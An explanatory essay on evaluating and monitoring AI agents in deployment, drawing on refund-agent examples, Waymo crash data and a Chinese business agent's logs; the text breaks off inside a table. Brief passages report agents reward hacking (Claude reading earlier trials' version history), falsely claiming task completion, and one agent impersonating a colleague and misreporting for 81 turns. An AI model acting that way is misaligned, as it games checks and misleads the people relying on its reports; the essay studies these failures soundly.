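# Can evaluation and feedback keep AI agents reliable as their capability grows?

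## What it means to close the loop between evaluation and deployment

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal with little or no human help. A chatbot can explain a shop's returns policy, while an agent can look up the order, apply the policy, refund the customer and email them. Ordinary software, which engineers call a harness or scaffold, feeds the model information, executes its tool calls and stores what has happened so far. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers, treats the model and harness together as the software that developers must maintain, because a change to a prompt or a tool can alter behaviour they had already accepted.

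Evaluating an agent means giving it a task and applying a rule to decide whether it succeeded, while deploying it means letting it act for real users. Developers can do both without connecting them if they publish a score, release the agent and never find out whether it performs as well in use as the score suggested. In a closed loop, someone detects the failures that occur in use, measures them correctly, makes a change based on them and checks that change in use. Closure means that this cycle works fast and accurately enough to keep failures within a stated limit. Nobody has settled whether developers can achieve or maintain closure as agents take on work that is longer, more varied and harder to check.

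### Capability and reliability

Suppose an online shop deploys an agent to handle refunds. Researchers often test such agents on *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark, or fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. Its retail part simulates a shop with a database of users, products and orders, and a written policy. The policy, reproduced in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), requires the agent to confirm the customer's identity, to list the details of a return and wait for an explicit yes, and to transfer the conversation to a person only when the request is outside what the agent can do.

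An agent's capability is what it can do at least some of the time under test conditions. Its reliability is how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely it does those things. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws these four dimensions from engineering practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A consistent refund agent gives the same answer each time it receives the same request. A robust one can still handle the request when the customer phrases it differently or a tool times out. A predictable one states a confidence that matches its chance of being right, and a safe one does limited damage when it fails. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant, because a person checks its work, but unacceptable on its own.

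A single success rate cannot separate capability from reliability. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts. The chance that three attempts all succeed, called pass^3, is about 42%, while the chance that at least one succeeds, called pass@3, is 98%. A programmer who can throw away two bad attempts cares about pass@3, but a shop that serves every customer once cares about pass^3. These figures assume that every request is equally hard. If the agent instead always handles three quarters of requests and never the rest, its average and pass^3 are both 75%, and the shop could send the requests the agent can't handle to its staff.

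### How errors compound

Long tasks widen the gap. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and errors are independent and never repaired, it completes *N* steps with probability *p*^*N*. At 99% per step, it completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time, and its chance of success drops below one half at 69 steps. Raising the per-step rate to 99.9% raises success on the 100-step task to about 90%. To complete that task 99% of the time, the agent can make only about one error per ten thousand steps.

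*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found a version of this pattern in data from METR, a research organisation. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes with a stated probability. This requires a human baseline, a record of how long people take, or how well they do, on the same task. A constant risk of failure per human minute fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve did. If the risk is constant, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent that completes a one-day task half the time would complete a two-day task a quarter of the time. The task length it completes 99% of the time would be about one seventieth of the length it completes half the time. The fit is loose, though, because constant risk predicts that 80% horizons are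 about a third as long as 50% horizons, while *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) puts them at between a quarter and a sixth.

Ord has since changed his mind. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes his later view that the risk probably declines as a task goes on, and objects that curves of success against task length cannot show this. For example, if half of the shop's requests are easy, with 99.9% success per step, and half are hard, with 95%, the agent completes about 79% of the mixture at 10 steps. If the mixture's risk per step were constant, the agent would complete 10% at 100 steps. It actually completes 46%, because nearly all the requests that get that far without failing are easy. The risk seems to fall even though it stays constant for each kind of request. Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the missing information. Zhao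 used them to analyze METR's data, under assumptions that the data cannot verify. The results for five leading models in an earlier release were evidence against a falling risk, but in a later release the answer depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

Errors are also not independent. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that the model Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. With independent errors, it would have succeeded on 33.0% of tasks about four times as long, but its actual rate was 22.2%. One proposed explanation is that an agent tends to persist with a wrong hypothesis once it has formed one. Yet the average over all ten models in the same experiment fell only from 76.3% to 50.5%, compared with the roughly 34% predicted by raising 76.3% to the fourth power. That comparison is rough, since an average of powers exceeds the power of an average, but it suggests that agents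 can do better or worse than *p*^*N*.

Repairing errors would lift an agent above the baseline. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for such repairs in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, using Claude to annotate the runs. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. They illustrate the problem with a run from another collection, in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Many of the failing agents had the means to notice a mistake and recover, though a sample of failures cannot show how often agents do so.

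### The loop, link by link

Most evaluation ends with a score. Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, call this open-loop because nobody checks whether the score can be trusted and nothing ensures that it leads to a change in the agent. *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* (2026) adds a stored failure case, a repair and a batch of tests built from past failures to the usual question, answer and score. The full cycle for a deployed agent is to observe what happens in use, judge it, find the cause, change the agent, check the change, release it and observe again. Suppose, for example, that the refund agent wrongly returns the whole price to the bank card whenever a customer has paid partly with a gift card.

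A shop may never learn that its agent gave a customer cash instead of shop credit, because the customer has little reason to complain. Ren and Ahn note that users who fail silently leave first, so the absence of a complaint cannot count as a success. Anthropic describes user feedback as sparse and skewed towards severe problems, and says live monitoring shows real behaviour but provides no correct answers to check it against. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends monitoring every step the agent takes, because loops and unused tools often don't show in the final answer. It also recommends attaching the record of those steps to each user's report.

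Next, a program, a person or an AI model has to decide that the refund was wrong. Evaluators call whichever does this the grader. Programs are fast and repeatable but reject valid answers that their programmers did not foresee. An AI grader, or model judge, can handle free text but needs calibration against people, who are slow and expensive. Anthropic's guide sketches a grader for this kind of request. The grader checks the database for a resolved ticket and a processed refund, requires calls to the tools that verify identity and send a confirmation, caps the amount at 100, and leaves tone and clarity to a model judge. Checking the database is sensible because an agent can announce a refund that never went through. But a small gift-card refund could pass, because no check compares the form of the refund with the way the customer paid. Errors in graders and test set-ups can also make an agent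 look weaker than it is, which is partly why the UK's AI Security Institute reads transcripts alongside pass rates.

When an agent issues a wrong refund, the error alone doesn't show what to fix. The agent may have misread the policy, or the order tool may have omitted the payment method. Anthropic's engineers had this problem with Claude Research, a system that divides a question among several searching agents. Ge and colleagues report that users complained it missed readily available information, and the team couldn't tell whether queries, sources or tools were to blame until it added tracing to the live system. A failure can also begin before the mistake that is visible. In 37 of 88 runs, Wang and colleagues judged that the failure began earlier than the step human annotators had marked as decisive.

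The change may be one line of instructions, a new field in the order tool or a different model. Returning the agent to an earlier state often achieves nothing, because the agent would repeat the faulty plan or policy that caused the failure. Wang and colleagues attribute 56 of the 95 failures to such faults.

A fix may also work only on the complaints that prompted it. The repair procedure in *Regimes* (2026) therefore keeps a fix only if it succeeds on examples that weren't used to tune it. *EvalRx* (2026) adds statistical support for the diagnosis and a check for whether the fix has broken anything else. The shop would test its fix on gift-card orders it had set aside, then rerun the ordinary refunds. Any clear drop from their near-perfect score would be a sign that the fix may have caused new errors.

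Releasing an update can also cause problems, because it can reach agents halfway through their work. The Claude Research team ran the old and new versions side by side and gradually moved traffic to the new one. After the release, the shop has to watch live orders again. Ge and colleagues found many controlled evaluations but much less published evidence from this kind of sustained operation.

Ren and Ahn also describe an inner loop, which corrects the evaluation itself. If the shop's grader passed the gift-card refunds, the shop has to repair the grader and rescore old runs, or the grader will pass the next fault of that kind as well.

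### Five conditions for closure

A team can repeat this loop diligently and improve nothing if its measurements are bad. To close the loop, the team needs a measure that tracks what users need (validity), leaves room for models to score higher than the current best (range), covers the situations that arise in use (coverage), resists gaming (integrity) and gives results before the system has changed (speed). All five might become harder to achieve as agents grow more general, with one agent taking on more kinds of work.

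Validity is weak even for narrow tests. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that about half of the articles discussed whether the benchmark measures what it claims to, and nearly all had a weakness somewhere. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank models, and found that accuracy on BBQ, a test of bias, agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) distinguishes whether a score is repeatable from whether the tasks cover enough of the domain and whether they are informative about deployment. A perfectly repeatable score can still fall short on either of the other two. A grader can also be narrower than the user's interest. In one flight-booking task, Claude Opus 4.5 failed because it used a loophole in the policy that, in Anthropic's judgement, served the customer better,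 though the airline might agree with the grader. A shop can define a correct refund, but experts may disagree about whether a market analysis is complete, so an agent that takes on market analyses as well as refunds does some work that has no agreed measure.

A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the best models. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) is a corrected Japanese translation of τ-bench. Claude Fable 5 scored 99.4% on the telecom tasks, which leaves almost nothing to measure. Broken tasks also create a false ceiling. About 10% of the original airline and retail tasks were invalid. In some, the customer's instructions did not settle which payment card to use, but the answer key named one, so success depended on luck. Separating the best models again requires harder and longer tasks, whose reference solutions and human baselines take more work to produce.

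Tests also become outdated. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) lists what can drift after an agent is deployed: memory and retrieved context, tool versions and data formats, and the environment or workload. Tests must also cover cases where the agent should do nothing. Anthropic learned this from testing web search, where checking only that a model searches when it should can produce one that searches for almost everything. Similarly, a test suite containing only deserved refunds would favour an agent that refunds everybody. Each new kind of work adds new situations to test, along with combinations that no tester listed.

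Integrity concerns reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the scorer did not intend, without doing the task. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by examining the version history left by earlier trials. Scoring rules can also have flaws that no agent has tried to exploit. The original τ-bench code treated persistent empty replies as infrastructure errors and dropped those runs. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, ended 75 of 150 airline runs with an empty reply and scored 93.3. When Yano and colleagues counted empty and malformed replies as failures, it scored 28.7. They do not suggest that the model was exploiting the rule, but training against such a score would reward empty replies. An agent with more tools has more ways to score well without doing the task.

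The speed of the loop depends partly on how much data a test needs. An A/B test, which sends some users to the old version and some to the new, takes days or weeks to give a clear result, and rare failures take far more trials to measure than common ones. If the shop has switched payment systems or models in the meantime, the result applies to an agent it no longer runs. Longer tasks add delay because the outcome of a week-long task can't be graded until the task ends.

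Growing capability might ease the same strains. Small gains at each step can add up to large ones over a long task, and better models can do evaluation work themselves. Yano and colleagues used AI models to translate the tasks, play the customer and test whether each airline and retail task was solvable. Wang and colleagues got their data by having Claude read whole runs, although they left out seven logs of more than 200,000 characters as too long for a person or a model to read in one pass. How much such help can do depends on whether the judging model goes wrong in the same places as the agent it judges. Yano and colleagues checked solvability with a single model and warn that its biases may have left some invalid tasks undetected.

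## Driverless taxis and the amount of evidence reliability takes

A driverless taxi is an agent with one job, driving on public roads without hitting anything or anyone, and its worst failures are easy to recognise. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, says its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US urban areas by June 2026. The company publishes its mileage and has to report its crashes to a federal regulator, so researchers can compare its crash rate with that of human drivers, which is possible for few other agents.

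### How many successes are enough

If an agent fails each of *n* independent trials with probability *p*, it has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of passing them all. To claim with 95% confidence that an agent's failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs it to pass enough trials without a failure that an agent with failure rate *p* would have had only a 5% chance of doing the same. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The numerator is about −3 and, when *p* is small, the denominator is about −*p*, so *n* is about 3/*p*.

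Showing that an agent is 99% reliable therefore takes 299 successes in a row, and showing that it is 99.9% reliable takes 2,995. The shop's agent in the earlier example mishandles refunds on gift-card orders. If such refunds make up 1% of requests, a random sample of 299 requests has a 95% chance of including at least one. But if the shop's staff write the 299 requests themselves and forget about gift cards, the agent will pass and the shop won't discover the problem.

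Good agents can also fail this test. An agent that fails once in a thousand requests has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299. The tester can continue after one failure, but the agent must then complete 473 trials in total without a second.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to driverless cars, with each mile as a trial and each death as a failure. The study used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports, so a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it matched that rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years. In a RAND statement quoted by Fortune (2016), Paddock said that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles, and that even 10 million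 would not support statistical conclusions about safety. She and Kalra concluded that test driving alone could not show that the cars were safe.

That conclusion holds for deaths, but testing for more common failures takes much less driving. Waymo estimates that human drivers in its areas have 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, so about 14 million miles without such a crash would be enough. Crashes with injuries of any severity are even more common. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) cites an early comparison over 7.1 million miles in which Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 80% below the human rate.

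Even 14 million miles is a lot to drive before carrying a passenger, and Waymo collected most of its evidence by running the service. Its cars drove 74,000 miles without a driver in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024. Waymo added San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023.

### Waymo's record

Waymo's latest comparison covers all 271.3 million miles and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

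| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The 95% figure is based on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The 95% confidence interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, or a reduction of 85% to 99%. The reduction also depends on the type of crash. Waymo counts 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, against 404 expected from human drivers, but 88 front-to-rear crashes against 169. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), an earlier peer-reviewed analysis of 56.7 million miles, also found the largest reduction at intersections. Head-on crashes are still too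 rare to support a firm conclusion, with nine that set off an airbag against 13 expected.

These are a company's figures about its own product. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made a separate comparison for 2021 to 2024 in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. In about 50 million driverless miles, they found 64 crashes that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places, a ratio of 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). For injury crashes the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32).

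In the earlier, smaller sample, Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, a ratio of 1.19, but the interval of 0.38 to 3.69 is compatible with both a large benefit and a large harm. Waymo's later data has nine injury crashes with cyclists against 65 expected, a clear reduction if one accepts its human benchmark.

It is not yet clear whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to detect a difference, and it does not report fatal crashes as a separate category. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles they studied, but human drivers in the same places would be expected to have only about one over that distance, and would have a one in three chance of having none. Over 271 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have about six. By this rough estimate, Waymo could claim a lower rate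 only if its cars had been in no more than one fatal crash over that distance.

### How researchers build the human rate

To estimate the human crash rate, Waymo divides the number of passenger vehicles in police-reported crashes by the miles such vehicles drove in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It counts vehicles rather than crashes because the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing its own crashed cars with the number of human crashes would make its cars look almost twice as dangerous as they are. It then weights the human rate towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also adds the estimated 32% that people never report to the police. This raises the human rate by almost half, and without it the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

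These choices can change the human rate a great deal. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. They averaged over the whole urbanized area and added no unreported crashes. To make the two sides comparable, they instead read the companies' crash descriptions and removed the minor Waymo crashes that they judged people would not have reported. On their figures, Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco was still about 76% lower than the human rate, though this is based on about five crashes. On Waymo's own figures, it was 90% lower. Waymo's rate is lower under both methods, which is better evidence than either result alone because the methods are so different. For all police-reportable crashes, however, Teoh and colleagues put the reduction in San Francisco at only 35%.

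Part of the reduction in injuries comes from driverless cars having no one inside to be hurt. In 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, the Waymo car was empty. Jang used federal data from several companies to estimate how much this matters. Someone was injured in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes and 66% of comparable human ones, but the driverless figure rises to 44% if one counts only occupied cars. Empty cars thus account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen about as much as injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty cars don't explain the whole benefit.

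People also disagree about which human drivers the taxis should be compared with. The human average includes people who drive drunk, distracted or aggressively. Teoh and colleagues consider it a legitimate baseline for how people actually drive, but point out that beating it does not make a service safe. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be stricter, but Waymo says the mileage data needed for it does not exist.

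The companies supply the crash descriptions. Jang had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, classify crashes from these descriptions, then checked its answers against separate data on where the vehicles touched. In 26 crashes the contact points showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified only seven. Jang had told it to go by contact points alone, and attributes the error to the companies' framing. A model judge that relies on an agent's own account of its work could make the same mistake.

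Finally, the good record covers only one company, Waymo. Cruise, a competitor owned by General Motors, had 41 possibly police-reportable crashes in driverless operation. It stopped operating driverless cars in October 2023, after one of them dragged a pedestrian. Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate for Waymo but not for Cruise, because no national rule requires companies to report mileage and only Waymo published enough mileage data.

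### From a school bus to a software fix

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. This can produce feedback quickly. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school on 23 January 2026, Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report on 28 January (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA opened an investigation. But the rule doesn't cover dangerous driving that doesn't lead to a crash.

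In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for school buses but then drove on while the bus still had its stop arm out. Waymo's recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), traces the fault to a software release of 20 August that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles. After the update, some cars wrongly classified themselves as blocking the bus and moved off to clear its path.

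Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, though the company recognised its significance only later. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). That month, Waymo's engineers noticed that these cases were becoming more frequent and found the cause. A safety committee approved an urgent fix on 30 October, and every affected car had it by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case. No collision had occurred by the time of the formal recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December.

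So far this is a closed loop, and a fairly fast one. But CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reported that on 1 December the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded its twentieth citation of the school year. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while pupils were boarding and leaving buses, and Waymo had refused. When asked about the federal investigation, the company pointed to its overall record on injuries. A closed loop keeps failures within a stated limit, and the district and Waymo did not agree on the limit. The district wanted a guarantee that the cars would obey the law, while Waymo's safety board had considered how often human drivers pass buses illegally.

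On 12 January 2026, another Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, also reports that five other vehicles passed the same bus. The November fix had corrected the car's reasoning about blocking a bus, but this time the wrong information came from a person. A count of illegal passes alone would make this look like the same failure, although the cause was different.

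On 9 November 2026, almost a year after the fix, the regulator announced an inquiry into whether it had worked, because most of the known incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. Both statements can be true if the later incidents fell mainly in the winter. But neither gives a rate of violations, because neither includes the number of stopped buses the cars met. The months since March also include the summer holidays.

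### Whether old miles still count

Before August 2025, Waymo had driven tens of millions of miles with the feature that later caused the trouble. Those miles could not reveal the fault because it appeared only after an update to another part of the software. More generally, the 3/*p* rule assumes that *p* stays the same throughout the test, but each release may change it.

If evidence from earlier releases didn't count, the time each release needed to prove its safety would depend on the kind of failure. Waymo's cars averaged about 2.8 million miles a week between January 2025 and June 2026. At that pace, a release would need about five weeks without a serious-injury crash to show that it was no worse than human drivers on that measure. Reaching RAND's figure for deaths would take almost two years. Waymo began replacing the August release after eleven weeks, which is long enough for the serious-injury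 comparison but not for the one on deaths.

Waymo therefore pools the miles from all its releases. It argues that most of the miles are recent because the service has grown, and that splitting the data would make the results less certain. It bases its claim that a new release is safe on the tests it runs before deployment, and uses the road record to check whether those tests can be trusted. This is a sensible way to carry old evidence forward, but the miles then support a different claim, that releases which pass Waymo's tests tend to be safe, and the sample of releases is far smaller than the sample of miles. The August release is a counterexample to that claim for school buses, though not necessarily for injuries.

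The problem is worse for a company that builds an agent on someone else's model. Replacing the model can change the agent's behaviour on every task, and the company may not be able to find out what changed. The shop could rerun its 299 test requests, but it could not simply add last year's successes to this year's.

### What a general-purpose agent lacks

Waymo's feedback loop depends on a single task, mandatory crash reports, logged mileage, gradual expansion and a comparison with human drivers. A general-purpose agent usually has only some of these, and often in a weaker form.

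Driverless taxis all do one task, so crashes in Phoenix and Austin can be counted together. An agent that handles refunds, writes code and prepares market analyses has no single type of failure to count, and success at one kind of work is poor evidence about another. Showing 99% reliability separately on twenty kinds of work would take 299 successes on each, or 5,980 in total, without a failure.

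An agent's mistakes are also easier to miss than a driverless taxi's. A wrong refund causes no physical damage, and the shop does not have to report it to a regulator. Even for taxis, the crash reports did not include the school bus incidents, which were identified through monitoring, school districts and the press.

Developers can log how often people use an agent, but a task is a less regular unit than a mile, since it may take a minute or a week. They still need some measure of use, because a growing service can have more incidents even as it becomes safer. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that recorded incidents with autonomous vehicles rose slightly over time while incidents per million miles fell slightly, though neither trend was statistically clear.

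Gradual expansion is the easiest of these conditions to copy. Waymo can also reimpose limits when problems appear. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that Waymo tightened its bad-weather restrictions on 20 April 2026, the same day one of its cars encountered a flooded road. When its cars were found to be at risk of driving into closed construction zones on freeways, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a fix, according to NHTSA. A shop can likewise limit its agent to small refunds, but a developer that sells a general agent to thousands of businesses has less control over where it is used.

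The human comparison may be the hardest to replace. Police forces had been recording crashes long before Waymo existed, but nobody keeps similar records of how often analysts overlook a competitor. Someone has to pay people to do the same work, which is one reason METR's suite has so few very long tasks. Checking the agent's work also takes a lot of time. If an expert needs an hour to check each market analysis, checking 2,995 of them would take about a year and a half of full-time work. The expert would also have to be very accurate, because a grader who wrongly rejects one good analysis in a hundred has a 95% chance of rejecting at least one in a run of 299 good ones.

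## SharpInsight, a business agent evaluated continuously in use

SharpInsight is an agent that answers business questions in Chinese. A user can chat with it, ask for a short answer, or request a long report, which typically takes about 15 minutes. It has no equivalent of Waymo's crash reports or human benchmark, so Ren and Ahn, whose team operates the agent, tried to build a feedback loop from its conversation logs.

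The evaluation excluded the 16.1% of turns that did not come from real users. These came from an internal test account and from clicks on suggested prompts, which returned stored reports. Only 0.2% of the stored reports failed to complete, compared with 7.9% of the reports real users ordered, so including them would have made the agent look more reliable than it was. The remaining 8,537 turns (each a request and the agent's response) came from 1,136 users in 4,393 sessions. Simple rules could check all of these turns for missing answers and delays. Judging the content costs more, so Claude Opus 5.5 judged only 107 sessions, a sample that deliberately overrepresented difficult ones.

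### Scores, raters and missing outcomes

Ren and Ahn treat a score as an imperfect reading of how well the agent did. In simplified notation, an evaluator's score for a piece of work is

*y* = *g*(*θ*) + *b* + *ε*, observed only when *M* = 1.

Here *θ* is the agent's true performance, which nobody can observe directly. The function *g* is the evaluator's scale, on which better work scores higher. The term *b* is the evaluator's bias, such as a preference for long answers, and *ε* is random noise. *M* is 1 if the outcome was observed and 0 otherwise.

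When a single evaluator gives a high score, the report may be good or the evaluator may be lenient. A second evaluator helps only if its biases differ from the first's. Ren and Ahn's design calls for a jury of models from different families, but the second evaluator in this study was Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same developer as the first.

*M* can bias estimates when the chance of observing an outcome depends on the outcome itself, which statisticians call data missing not at random. Suppose the shop's refund agent handles 800 of 1,000 requests well and 200 badly. If 2% of the satisfied customers and 20% of the dissatisfied ones leave a rating, the shop gets 16 good ratings and 40 bad ones, an apparent success rate of 29%. If the shop instead counts everyone who doesn't complain as satisfied, and 60 of the 200 complain, the apparent rate is 94%. The true rate is 80%, and collecting more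 data the same way would not bring either estimate closer.

Ratings can be this misleading in practice. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployment whose ratings implied a quality of 34%, while the corrected estimate was 83%, though both figures come from their own earlier filing. They also simulated biased ratings on a public dataset. When their method included rough knowledge of how much more often unhappy users respond, its estimates were within 4 to 13 percentage points of the truth. Without that knowledge, the estimates were off by 22 to 33 points, because many combinations of quality and response rates would produce the same ratings.

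Counting silence as success is also common. *Reporting metrics & attributes*, the documentation for the commercial support agent Fin, defines an "assumed resolution" as a conversation in which the customer leaves after an answer without asking for a person. Fin reports these separately from confirmed resolutions and tracks how many customers come back within 24, 48 or 72 hours, so a shop can see how much of its resolution rate is assumed. Some of those customers may have given up, a problem that Castellanos, Yom-Tov and Goldberg studied in text-based customer service in *Silent Abandonment in Contact Centers* (2023). An agent can make the problem worse by claiming to have finished when it hasn't, because a customer who believes the claim has no reason to complain. According to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), such claims made up 75.8% of failures on AppWorld, a test with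 simulated personal apps, among agents that explicitly signal completion.

Ren and Ahn look at what the user does next instead of relying on complaints. They record the outcome as unknown, rather than as a success, if the user doesn't return within a set period. The next session repeated the request in 38.6% of cases after a failure, compared with 6.4% after a success. Although 63.4% of sessions had only one turn, users came back after 71.5% of those, so there was some later evidence for most single-turn sessions.

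Users were more likely to return within a week after a failure (79.1%) than after a success (60.4%), probably because many were trying again. A team that used the return rate to measure satisfaction would have been rewarding failure. When Ren and Ahn excluded repeated requests, the rates became 47.5% after a failure and 55.7% after a success. The intervals overlap, and they acknowledge that part of the reversal follows from the new definition.

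### What run-time checks missed

Run-time checks track whether each step happened, whether an answer arrived and how long it took. By these checks, 3.6% of turns failed, which affected 5.6% of sessions and 10.3% of users. Very fast answers were a better warning sign of failure than slow ones. In normal chat, 38.7% of answers that arrived within five seconds were failures, compared with at most 0.2% of those that took between 10 and 120 seconds.

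The other checks covered whether the content met a checklist, whether the agent followed its instructions, and whether the user had to repeat a request or gave up. Of the 107 closely judged sessions, 55 were flagged by at least one check, but only six were flagged by the run-time checks. In 27 sessions, the only sign of trouble was in how the conversation went.

The sample favoured difficult sessions, so the service doesn't fail in half of all its sessions. Better run-time checks would have caught more than six, because the existing rules caught only a third of the execution failures the AI evaluator identified. Even rules that caught three times as many would have missed about two thirds of the flagged sessions. Some of the flags may also be false alarms, since nobody asked users why they repeated their request after 12.6% of successful turns.

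### The inner loop

To correct the evaluation, the team must be able to rescore old sessions with little computation. Ren and Ahn therefore have the AI evaluator answer narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether a report reaches a conclusion, and a fixed rule combines the answers into a score. They can then change the rule without having the evaluator judge the sessions again.

A question counts only if the agreement between Opus and Sonnet meets a kappa threshold of 0.60. Kappa is 0 when two raters agree no more than by chance and 1 when they always agree. When the models labelled each session's outcome directly, kappa was 0.63. Deriving the outcome from narrow questions raised it to 0.81. A question about whether the agent overclaimed had a kappa of only 0.21, with Opus flagging 53 cases and Sonnet 15. Dropping this and other unreliable questions cut flags for breaches of the agent's instructions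 from 63 to 14.

Some errors were more basic. A keyword rule meant to find mentions of humans also matched "artificial intelligence", because the Chinese term begins with the same two characters. These false matches made up 87% of the rule's matches.

The most serious error affected the long reports. To save money, the team had given the evaluators only the beginning and end of long answers, and the audit found that the evaluators had seen a median of about 6% of each long report. When they read 20 reports in full, the average score fell from 0.92 to 0.79, and the share of reports with no conflicting content fell from 90% to 5%.

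That one item accounts for the whole drop. The other four items that counted had pass rates of 90% to 100% on the full text, and the five rates average 79%. The reports were nearly always complete but nearly always inconsistent, which somebody who saw only the 0.79 might mistake for slight weakness all round. Comparing the two models' answers could not have exposed the problem, because two evaluators given the same excerpt can agree about a report that neither has read in full.

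Nobody has yet checked the 19 failing reports against human judgements, and a yes-or-no item does not distinguish a trivial inconsistency from one that undermines the conclusion. Agreement between two models would not resolve either problem.

The evaluation also needs new checks when it is used for other kinds of work. Ren and Ahn applied part of it to 60 public conversations with a general-purpose assistant. The AI evaluator's questions needed no changes, but the keyword rule for detecting repeated requests found 21% of them, down from 46%.

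### How large a regression the release gate can detect

The outer loop turns findings into changes to the agent. Before a new version reaches more users, it has to pass a release gate, a set of tests that compare it with the current version. Ren and Ahn's gate blocks any version that breaks certain absolute rules or shows a statistically significant decline on anything else. The gate's value depends on how often it raises false alarms and how large a decline it can miss.

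To count false alarms, they randomly split the users in half 4,000 times and compared the halves. Both halves had used the same agent, so every alarm was false. A test that treated each turn as independent raised at least one alarm in 98% of the splits. Checking seven metrics explains only part of this, since seven independent tests at that threshold would raise at least one false alarm about 28% of the time. The larger problem is that turns from the same user resemble each other, so a few heavy users can shift the average of a whole half. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) gives another example of this mistake from its pilot data. Pooling three models' reviews of the same code changes gave an apparently significant p-value of 0.044, which rose to 0.19 once the analysis grouped the reviews by code change.

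The corrected gate treats users as the independent units and uses half of the splits to set a threshold for each metric. On the other half of the splits, it raised a false alarm 4.5% of the time. Ren and Ahn then inserted artificial faults, such as blank answers, into the logs of one half of the users to find the smallest rise the gate would catch 80% of the time.

| Metric | Normal level | False alarms, per-turn test | False alarms, corrected gate | Smallest rise caught 80% of the time |
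|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed turns | 3.6% | 36% | 0.9% | 3.2 points |
| Failed long reports | 8.0% | 30% | 0.3% | 9.7 points |
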